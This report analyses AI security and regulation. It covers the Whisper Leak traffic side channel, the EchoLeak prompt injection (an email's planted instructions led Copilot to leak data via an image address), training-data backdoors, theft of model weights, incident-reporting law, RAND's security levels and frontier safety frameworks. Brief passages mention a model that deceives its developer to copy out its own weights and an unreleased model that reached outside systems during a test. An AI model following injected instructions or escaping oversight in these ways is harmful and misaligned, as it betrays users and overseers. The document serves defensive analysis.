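*Whisper Leak*, a 2025 study by Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft, showed that an observer of encrypted replies could identify a conversation's topic without reconstructing the text. The researchers asked 28 language models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, along with about 11,700 unrelated questions. They trained a classifier on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. For many models, it scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it finds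 with the share of its alarms that are correct.

They also estimated how it would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For many models, they reported that it would flag only conversations on that topic and would find 5–20% of them, or 5 to 20 of the 100 in a million conversations.

The estimate of no false alarms may be too low, because a test with 11,700 unrelated conversations could miss an error that occurs once in 4,000. At that rate, the classifier would flag about 250 innocent people in the same million conversations, far more than the number of guilty or curious people it found. A government that acted on these alarms could harm people who had never asked about the subject.

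More encryption would not have stopped this leak, because TLS was working as designed. Access control would not have helped either, since the observer never logged in. The researchers tested adding random padding, sending tokens in batches, and inserting dummy messages. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced protections after the researchers told them about the leak. OpenAI and Microsoft added text of random length to each piece of an answer, which Microsoft considered enough to remove the practical risk to its own service.

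The financial rules deal poorly with this leak because a company that encrypts its traffic has met their specific requirement for data in transit. Article 32's vaguer wording is more useful because a regulator could argue that "appropriate" security includes padding if the risk to users is serious and padding costs little.

### Open databases and suppliers

Many leaks have simpler causes. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in readable form, secret keys and details of internal systems. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. It is not publicly known whether anyone else had found it before Wiz did.

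Access control would have stopped the DeepSeek leak. A password requirement would have kept out casual visitors, and limiting connections to the company's own network would have been safer still. Encrypting the database's disks would not have helped, because a database decrypts stored records for anyone who can search it. If DeepSeek had encrypted each chat separately and kept the keys elsewhere, visitors would have seen only ciphertext, but the logs would have been harder for its staff to use.

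Services that follow ETSI's standard must log user actions, but the logs need not contain the full text of every chat. Saltmarsh could record which account sent each request and when, and delete the text after keeping it for a few days to investigate faults.

Suppliers create further copies of user data. In November 2025 OpenAI told users of its API that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website. The stolen data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but not chats or API keys. OpenAI's own access controls could not have prevented the theft because the data was on Mixpanel's systems. Better controls at Mixpanel might have prevented it, and OpenAI could have limited the damage by sending Mixpanel codes instead of names and email addresses. The Fireworks breaches of October 2026 were more serious for users because the attackers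 reached chat transcripts.

Requiring encryption by contract gives limited protection in such cases, because a supplier has to read data to analyse it. An insurer that relies on the New York regulation should therefore ask Saltmarsh who can decrypt the insurer's prompts and whether Saltmarsh's own suppliers receive them.

Surveys suggest that weak access control is common. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 97% of organisations that reported a security incident involving their AI models or applications lacked proper AI access controls. The Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations for the report, all of which had suffered a data breach. Only 13% of them reported an AI incident, so the 97% refers to about 76 organisations out of 78. The figure also doesn't show that missing controls caused the incidents, because many of the other organisations may have lacked them too.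 IBM, which sponsored the report, sells security products and benefits when organisations worry about security.

### An agent with valid permissions

An AI agent, which can take actions such as searching files and sending messages, may disclose a file it was authorized to open. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and documents. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

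The attack began when an employee received an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for Copilot. She did not need to open it. When she later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email along with her other documents and could follow the instructions as if they were hers. The instructions were to find sensitive information and put it in the address of an image. Her software then tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker.

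Encryption would not have stopped this attack, since the system decrypts files for an assistant acting for an authorised employee. Ordinary access control would not have stopped it either, because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. Tighter permissions could have reduced the damage, since the attacker would have had much less to take if the employee had had access to 50 files instead of 50,000.

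ETSI's standard requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risks. This rule would stop Saltmarsh from giving a scheduling agent access to its claim files. It helps less with an agent that answers questions about claims, because that agent needs the files and the incoming letters, and any letter could contain an attacker's instructions.

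A better control would be based on the agent's combined permissions. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one blocks this kind of theft. Saltmarsh could let its agent read claim files and policyholders' letters but prevent it from loading outside images or sending messages without an employee's approval.

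Approval also helps when no attacker is involved and the agent attaches the wrong claimant's file to a reply. But an employee who approves 300 replies a day will probably stop opening the attachments. Saltmarsh could have a separate program check that every attached file belongs to the recipient, and send a reply to an employee only if it fails the check. This is also a form of access control, but it applies to the recipient of the file rather than the agent that opens it.

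## Resilience, recovery and incident reports

Some attacks succeed despite every safeguard, so several instruments also cover what a company does afterwards. Resilience is a system's ability to keep working through an attack or fault, or to recover soon after. It differs from robustness, the ability to behave correctly on unusual or hostile input, and from confidentiality, the protection of information from people who have no right to it. Saltmarsh's claims model is robust if it reads a smudged form correctly. The service is resilient if an intruder corrupts the model and Saltmarsh has it working again within three hours. A thief who copies the weights without changing them breaches confidentiality but leaves the service as robust and resilient as before.

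Official texts do not always keep security, robustness and resilience distinct. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses NIST's definitions, under which security concerns confidentiality, integrity and availability, and robustness concerns how well a system performs. The AI Act uses "resilient" for both security and robustness. Its recital on technical robustness, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, explains robustness in terms of resilience to problems such as errors, faults and unexpected situations.

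### Recovery in Article 15 and the European standard

Article 15 of the Act, which will apply to high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest, covers resilience in two paragraphs. Paragraph 4, in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers errors and faults and lists backup or fail-safe plans as one possible solution. If Saltmarsh's software for setting health premiums started producing absurd prices, a fail-safe could switch it to last year's price table until staff found the cause.

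Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties "to alter their use, outputs or performance", for example by an intruder who edits the premium software to give friends a discount. Where appropriate, providers must be able to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks such as data poisoning. The duty to resolve attacks comes close to a duty to recover from them, but neither paragraph sets a time limit or requires a backup. Article 55's clause on cybersecurity for general-purpose models doesn't mention recovery, so the AI Office could require it only by treating it as part of "adequate" protection.

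ETSI's EN 304 223 is more specific:

| Provision | Who it applies to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan | Developers and system operators | Requirement |
| Tailor disaster recovery plans to attacks aimed at AI systems | System operators | Requirement |
| Ensure that a known good state can be restored | System operators | Recommendation |
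| Help users and affected entities to contain an incident, under a process agreed in users' contracts | Developers and system operators | Recommendation |

Saltmarsh has to test its recovery plan, but the standard does not specify what the test must achieve. Saltmarsh could therefore claim to conform even if the plan could restore only a model that nobody had checked.

### Keeping a known good state

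A known good state is a saved version of a system that the company has reason to trust. Restoring it takes more than the weights. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists other things a recovery package may need, including the earlier configuration, the versions of tools and APIs, and any steps for converting stored data. If Saltmarsh restored January's weights but kept June's filters and standing instructions, it would be running a combination that nobody had tested.

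Saltmarsh could maintain its known good state as follows:

1. When a version passes its safety and accuracy tests, engineers save the weights, instructions, filters and serving software together and record a hash of each.
2. They store this package where the accounts that run the service cannot change or delete it, and keep an encrypted copy offline with the key somewhere else.
3. Every few months, they restore the package on spare machines, check the hashes and repeat the tests.
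4. After an attack, they close the intruder's route before they restore the service, so that the intruder cannot simply corrupt it again.

The separate storage matters most because, as *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) points out, protected earlier versions remain useful even if the company failed to prevent or detect the attack. But every copy of the weights is also another file that could be stolen, so Saltmarsh has to record the backups in its registry and guard them too.

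Restoring the model does not undo what the corrupted version did. If that version wrongly rejected 3,000 claims, staff have to find those claims and assess them again. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying irreversible actions before an updated agent is deployed and controlling them more strictly. Saltmarsh might, for example, let the model draft rejections but have an employee send them.

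### Why a recent backup may be useless

Suppose a company makes a backup every b days, keeps each one for R days, and discovers damage T days after it happened. It can count on having a clean backup only if:

T + b ≤ R

Saltmarsh keeps daily backups for 30 days, so it can undo tampering that it notices within 29 days. If an intruder altered the weights 45 days ago, every backup contains the altered version. The company also has to work out when the tampering began. The experiments in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* restored files from a known recovery point and did not test how to estimate when the corruption started.

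Poisoned training data can stay hidden much longer. An attacker might plant web pages that teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers. ETSI's standard warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". Suppose Saltmarsh finishes training its assistant in January and learns in September that some of the pages carried a backdoor. The finished model has always contained the backdoor, so every backup contains it too. Each backup still matches its hash, but restoring one would bring the backdoor back.

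Saltmarsh would have to return to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on those pages, and there may be hardly any. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If an attacker's 250 documents were spread evenly through Saltmarsh's 60-day training run, the model would train on about four a day. Almost all of its 240 checkpoints would be saved after the first poisoned document, and the only sure remedy would be to repeat nearly the whole run.

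Recovery takes much less retraining if the attacker poisoned only the smaller dataset used for post-training. Saltmarsh could then go back to the end of pre-training, so it should keep that checkpoint for as long as it uses the model. To choose the right checkpoint, it needs to know which data the model trained on and when. ETSI's standard requires developers to document where they got public training data, and recommends recording each source and the time of collection. Saltmarsh could use those records, together with a log of the order in which the training program read the files, to identify the checkpoints saved before the model trained on poisoned data.

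Detailed records can create a privacy risk. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model by sending model updates, rather than raw data, to a central server. *PDLRecover* (2025) describes earlier methods that repair a poisoned model from stored copies of each organisation's updates. If hospitals trained a model this way, the server's operator might learn about their patients from the stored updates. *PDLRecover* proposes a more private recovery method.

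A poisoned model may also have descendants, such as fine-tuned versions and smaller models that Saltmarsh distilled from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a company claiming to have recovered should state which descendants it repaired and tested, and which it could not reach. If Saltmarsh licensed a copy to a hospital group, it can send a replacement but may be unable to check that the group installed it.

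There is little research on recovery. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, counted 452 safeguards in the literature and classed only two as recovery. *AI Security Priorities* says that existing incident response methods cover data leaks reasonably well but mostly leave out model theft and tampering. It calls for tested playbooks and for tools that can return a system to a known safe checkpoint. A developer that follows ETSI's standard therefore has to write much of its recovery plan without an established template.

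### Which incidents a developer must report

The AI Act, the Code of Practice and the American state acts require developers to report incidents to an authority, but ETSI's standard does not. The acts and the Code differ more in how they define an incident than in their reporting deadlines.

| Instrument | When theft of weights counts | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
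| AI Act, Article 55 | When it leads to one of the harms in the Act's definition | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Code of Practice, for signatories | Named as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after becoming aware | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | When it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
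| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | When it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | When it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

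Illinois delays its framework duty until 2028, but the clause on incidents has no separate start date, so it should apply when the act takes effect. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives that date as 1 January 2027.

Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents". The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, but it does not mention stolen model weights.

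The glossary in the European Commission's text of the Code defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor, so an intruder who opened the file without copying anything would count. The five-day reporting limit also applies when a signatory only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved in such a breach. The Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

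A signatory's first report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the response so far. The company updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final report, with the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has published a template for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company must record which information is still missing, and reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though it remains to be seen whether this principle will hold in practice.

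The state acts share a definition of "critical safety incident". It includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only where that "results in death or bodily injury". This condition probably applies to all three acts, because it comes after their shared object, "the model weights". A lawyer could argue that it applies only to exfiltration, so that unauthorised access counts even if nobody is hurt.

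All three acts also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This requirement may not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, even if the thief is dangerous, because the theft must first meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

One part of the definition requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If Saltmarsh's assistant tricked the monitoring system and copied out its own weights, the company might well have to report the incident, though it would not have to if an employee did the same.

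The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have made more thefts of model weights reportable. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a theft would have counted if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's. New York's reporting deadline is still much shorter than California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it doesn't apply to thefts that fall outside the new test.

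The state acts also require developers to report incidents if their revenue is too low for them to have to publish a framework. However, the New York State Senate's text provides penalties only for large developers that fail to report.

### A theft that nobody noticed for three months

Suppose a thief uses an engineer's account to copy the weights of Saltmarsh's retrained assistant on 1 March 2027. Saltmarsh has signed the Code and is large enough for the state acts to apply. On 1 June, an analyst reviewing old logs finds the transfer. There has been no ransom demand, the weights have not appeared online, and nobody is known to have used them.

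| Rule | Whom Saltmarsh must tell |
|---|---|
| Code of Practice | The AI Office, by 6 June |
| AI Act, if Saltmarsh had not signed the Code | Possibly nobody |
| California, New York and Illinois | Nobody |
| EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract promises customers notice |
| GDPR | A data protection authority, by 4 June where feasible, if the weights contain personal data and the theft may put people at risk |

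Saltmarsh should report the theft, although its lawyers could dispute the first row. The Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and a theft without known harm may not be a "serious incident" under the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 115* also describes an incident that the model's development or use causes, whereas here the model was stolen. But the Code expressly names exfiltration by an unauthorised actor, and under the lawyers' reading those words would rarely apply to an ordinary theft. The Code's recitals also call for an interpretation that serves the aim of reducing systemic risk.

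A company that had not signed would have a stronger case for not reporting the incident. The AI Office could reply that losing exclusive control of weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars is serious harm to property, but Saltmarsh still has the weights and its service still works.

If Saltmarsh's published framework commits it to report every theft of weights, staying silent would violate the California and New York acts, even though those acts do not otherwise require it to report this theft. In Illinois, the duty to follow a framework would not yet apply.

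If someone used the stolen model in December to injure a person, the theft could become reportable. New York's 72-hour reporting period would start once Saltmarsh knew enough to believe the theft had led to the injury. Saltmarsh might never find out, because it cannot see what the thief does with the copy.

### What a report can still achieve

Recovery measures are of little use to Saltmarsh here, because its service never stopped. The company can close the engineer's account, replace its keys and look for other intrusions, but new keys do not affect a copy that the thief has already decrypted. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, so Saltmarsh could close the case without getting the weights back.

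A report can still help others prevent harm. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says incident reporting is meant to let governments intervene before an incident escalates. An intelligence agency might recognise the thief's methods, and other developers could check whether the same intruder had entered their systems. Hosting firms could look for the stolen model on their machines, especially if Saltmarsh had watermarked it. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, health and security agencies could prepare.

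Almost all of these benefits depend on reporting before anyone is hurt, so the states' injury condition is hard to defend for thefts. Some condition is reasonable for unauthorised access, since otherwise a company might have to report every engineer who opened a checkpoint without approval. A legislature could keep the injury condition for unauthorised access and drop it for theft.

Faster detection would help more than shorter deadlines. Saltmarsh took 92 days to discover the theft, so under the Code's five-day deadline a report would reach the AI Office up to 97 days after the theft. Cutting the deadline to three days would save two days, while discovering the theft within a month would save about two months. The Code's reporting commitment encourages detection to some extent. It requires signatories to look for incidents in police reports, news and research papers, and to help outsiders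 report them, but a quiet theft is unlikely to show up in any of those.

Companies also have reasons not to report a theft that nobody else knows about. A report could lead the AI Office to ask whether the company's protection was adequate, and customers might leave if the news got out. The state acts reduce the risk of publicity by exempting incident reports from public records laws. Officials will publish only anonymised totals, starting in California in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. California's first total may leave out some thefts of weights, because developers do not have to report a theft that has hurt nobody.

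## How much security is enough, and who checks

When a model is reported stolen, officials will want to know whether the developer's security was adequate, but neither Article 55 nor the American state acts give them a scale to judge by. The best-known scale, from RAND's 2024 report on model weights, defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop.

### How RAND built its scale

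RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. In the most ordinary, an intruder exploits a flaw in outdated software or guesses a password. Others include bribing an employee, placing an accomplice in a job at the company and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

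RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Each class can do everything the weaker ones can. The experts rated how feasible each attack was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with basic security. A countermeasure generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it stops. For example, if criminals scored 1 for reading secrets from a computer's radio emissions and state groups scored 3, protection against that attack would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook all eight.

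| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor authentication, least privilege, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Central weight storage, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people |
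| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

At SL3, a company assumes that the attacker is already inside or knows of software flaws that nobody else has found. It reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights and sets up decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. It also hires an elite outside red team to attack its systems and gives the team access to its designs and code.

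At SL5, the company keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for production use. It writes its own software or buys it from an extremely reliable source. Its models take the same time over every calculation, so an observer learns nothing from the timing. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

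RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker gets past each layer with probability q, the chance of getting past all k layers is qᵏ. An attacker who gets past each layer half the time has a 25% chance of getting past two layers, 6% for four and 0.4% for eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account at Saltmarsh controls two of its four layers, a thief who takes over that account gets past both.

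The experts' scores describe a single operation, and repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success. An operation with a 5% chance of success has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operations. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

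RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A regulator could still use them to spot a company that falls well short of what experts expect. They are less suitable for close cases, because one company may reach the same security by other means, and another that follows nearly every measure may have left one copy of the weights unprotected.

### A standard for the highest level

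In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) begin to turn the top level into requirements that a company can plan for. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose participants include security staff from frontier developers. The standard is voluntary, and the March 2026 version is a preliminary draft, numbered 0.1. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

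The draft addresses an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of public knowledge. The main expected use is a model that automates AI research inside the company. The draft allows no public access to the protected network, but such a model would be valuable even if no customer used it.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, copying the text of each control they use and adding their own values and guidance. For example, one control requires an organisation to "prevent the exfiltration of information" and to test whether it can, which could be interpreted in many ways. The draft adds that hardware must limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that a theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. NIST's own overlay for AI developers was still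 only planned in October 2026.

Other requirements are just as concrete:

- Systems that use the weights directly sit in "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave stays within one facility and has no network link to other enclaves.
- Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Staff must test and cryptographically sign every program before it enters.
- Two people must approve important operations on the weights, and at least one of them must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.
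- Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose it.
- Racks in the enclaves weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, which reduces their power by a factor of ten billion.

The draft does not set a number for the cap on outgoing data. Suppose Saltmarsh wants stealing its assistant's weights to take at least two years, even if the thief compresses them fourfold to 250 gigabytes. It would have to limit the enclave's output to about 4 kB per second. Giving 2,000 employees short answers already takes 3.5 kB per second, so heavier use would soon exceed the limit. The method also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs staff need. If they are not, Thiergart and colleagues say, the company needs other controls.

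Any transfer above the cap must use encrypted physical media. If Saltmarsh trained a model at two sites, someone would have to carry disks between them, whereas current distributed training exchanges data continuously. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, but they call this speculative and accept that training across sites may be infeasible.

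The draft acknowledges that some protections are not ready. Nvidia's current chips rely on the main processor for part of their protection, and chip makers need years to add the missing features. Nobody can reliably detect training data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker, so the draft requires companies to isolate and screen incoming data while they fund better methods. Private employers may also be unable to vet staff well enough without government help.

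Under the draft, a company's own security chief would certify its secure buildings, and one of the draft's open questions is whether that gives meaningful assurance. This version has no measures specifically for misaligned models that try to copy themselves out, although many of its defences against state attackers would also hinder such models.

### Secrets that are not weights

A company could meet every security requirement for model weights and still lose the knowledge a rival needs to train a similar model. RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, applies the earlier method to that problem. It identifies 44 attack vectors and defines five "insight security levels", again matched to five classes of attacker.

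Suppose Saltmarsh's engineers find a way to halve the cost of training and can describe it in half a page. An output cap of 4 kB per second would let that description through in less than a second. A visitor might also read it on an unattended screen, or an engineer might explain it to a friend at another company.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation the central principle, dividing knowledge so that few people know any insight in full. At Saltmarsh, the staff who prepare training data would not learn how others had redesigned the network. The lower levels mostly extend ordinary company security, and formal classification of insights begins at the third level. The top two can require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These rules would hinder researchers more than limits on copying weights, because researchers can run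 a model without having a copy of it but cannot easily build on an idea that colleagues may not share with them.

The legal instruments barely address the theft of algorithmic insights. The cybersecurity clause in the American state acts covers only weights, and Appendix 4 of the EU's Code mainly protects parameters. Recital 115 of the AI Act mentions algorithms, so the AI Office could consider them when it decides what security is adequate. It would then have to choose which insights matter, a decision that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave to each organisation. A thief needs only enough chips to run stolen weights, but also needs data and skilled staff to use a stolen insight.

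### What the leading developers promise

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, including the theft of their models. These documents show how much security the companies themselves consider enough, and some companies have promised less over time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. It also narrowed the security standard for the company's next tier of models by dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to systems that process the weights. The change took effect eight days before Anthropic released the first model in that tier. On this point, the new standard fell short of RAND's SL3,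 which covers insiders.

Anthropic (2026) made a larger change that February, in version 3.0. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the old policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required measures in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that some of its commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Otherwise, it argues, it might fall behind, which it thinks would make the world less safe. It now presents some measures, including one of RAND's higher security levels, as recommendations for the whole industry.

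OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and during development too for models with "Critical" capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, notes that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capability. In August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and was preparing a new version of the framework.

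Both companies also have separate documents for regulators. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with California's act and the EU's Code. OpenAI says its older framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. This split may have legal consequences, since California can fine a developer for breaking its published frontier AI framework. If only the newer document counts as that framework, OpenAI can revise the more ambitious promises in the older one without risking a fine under that rule.

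Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 is the most closely tied to RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. Meta's 2025 framework also adjusts security to capability, and allows only a small number of experts to access a model that reaches the critical threshold. In August 2025, xAI stated that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state thief, but did not describe the measures.

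### Grading the promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Overall scores were low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

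Two of the criteria concern security. The first is whether a company states how secure a model must be at each level of capability. The second covers the measures the company will take, with 60% of the score for defining them precisely and 40% for evidence that they are sufficient.

| Company | States how secure a model must be | Describes its measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 25% | 74% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 49% |
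| Anthropic | 30% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 5% | 40% |
| Google DeepMind | 63% | 25% |
| Meta | 38% | 10% |
| xAI | 13% | 0% |

The companies rank in nearly opposite order in the two columns. Google DeepMind says clearly which attackers it wants to stop but little about how, while Amazon describes its encryption and key management in almost three pages but is vaguer about the goal. An outsider needs both the goal and the methods to judge whether security is adequate, and no company in the study comes close to providing both.

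The scores measure what companies publish, not how secure they are. Amazon earns credit for naming AES-256 and a certified key service, though neither would stop an engineer with valid permissions. xAI may protect its models better than its single sentence suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, one of the graded companies. They graded the 2025 versions of the frameworks, so Anthropic's score does not reflect version 3.0.

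Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both removed commitments. In February 2025, xAI promised outside red-team tests of its safeguards. By August, it said only that it might give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's new version let the company justify releasing a model by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. Neither company explained its changes clearly, whereas Anthropic published long arguments for dropping its pause commitment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that every framework include a log of changes and the reasons for them, so that outsiders can tell whether a change fixes a mistake or weakens a commitment.

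### Who checks

Four kinds of outside check could test whether a developer's security is as good as it says.

| Check | Who carries it out | What they compare the company with |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report under the EU's Code | The AI Office | The company's own Security Goal, and the Act |
| Reviews and red teams under Appendix 4.5 | Outside reviewers and testers | The company's own Security Goal |
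| Assessment against EN 304 223, using ETSI's TS 104 216 | An assessor, usually because a customer asks | The standard's provisions |
| Annual audit in Illinois, from 2028 | An independent auditor | The company's own published framework |

The company writes at least part of the text that the examiner applies in every case except the assessment against ETSI's standard. ETSI's provisions are written outside the company, but requiring "proportionate protections" for weights leaves the assessor with much the same problem, unless TS 104 216 specifies what to test.

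Appendix 4.5 of the Code covers security assurance, meaning evidence that the other measures work. It includes independent external reviews and regular red-teaming, and the results can support the security section of the Model Report. But two companies can buy very different tests and call both red-teaming. Saltmarsh might pay a small firm to spend a week scanning its public website. RAND's SL3 calls for an elite, well-funded team that sees the designs, tries insider attacks and tries to steal the weights, and its SL4 adds testers with experience of intelligence agencies. The AI Office should ask what the testers could see, how long they had and what they tried to take.

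A failed attack is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If a red team makes n independent attempts and none succeeds, the success rate p could still plausibly be as high as:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten red-team attacks in a row would all fail only 5% of the time if each had about a 26% chance of success. For 100 attacks, that chance of success is about 3%. A state with better tools than the red team could succeed more often. A successful attack is more informative than a failed one because it shows the company a route it has to close.

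The Illinois audit is narrower, because a company can pass by following a weak framework. An auditor who checks only a sample of records can also miss violations. Suppose Saltmarsh promised that two people would approve every copy of its weights, made 5,000 copies in a year and broke the rule for 50 of them. An auditor who examined 100 copies at random would have about a 36% chance of finding no violation. If Saltmarsh kept reliable digital logs, a program could check all 5,000.

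Only the AI Office can order a developer to improve its security, and it has used its powers cautiously. Its known steps since August 2026 have been requests for information. No fine or formal finding about the protection of weights appears to have become public by early December, so developers still do not know what the Office considers adequate. Its first decision on protecting weights could influence them more than any of the four checks, because lawyers at every other company would read it as a guide to the minimum.

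### The case for a minimum level

The drafters of the Code dropped a minimum of SL3, and none of the American state acts sets one. The argument that the law should set one has four premises:

1. The theft of a very capable model could seriously harm people outside the company.
2. A developer left to choose will therefore buy less security than the public needs.
3. Existing duties do not close the gap.
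4. Officials can define a minimum level and check it well enough.

Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt the first premise. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as Saltmarsh's, a thief gains only a few months' lead. Supporters of a minimum can accept this and exempt models that are no more dangerous than a downloadable one, as the Code does. The objection is weaker for models that automate AI research. A thief who had such a model for six months could use it to build better ones, and would keep some of the advantage after downloadable models caught up with the original.

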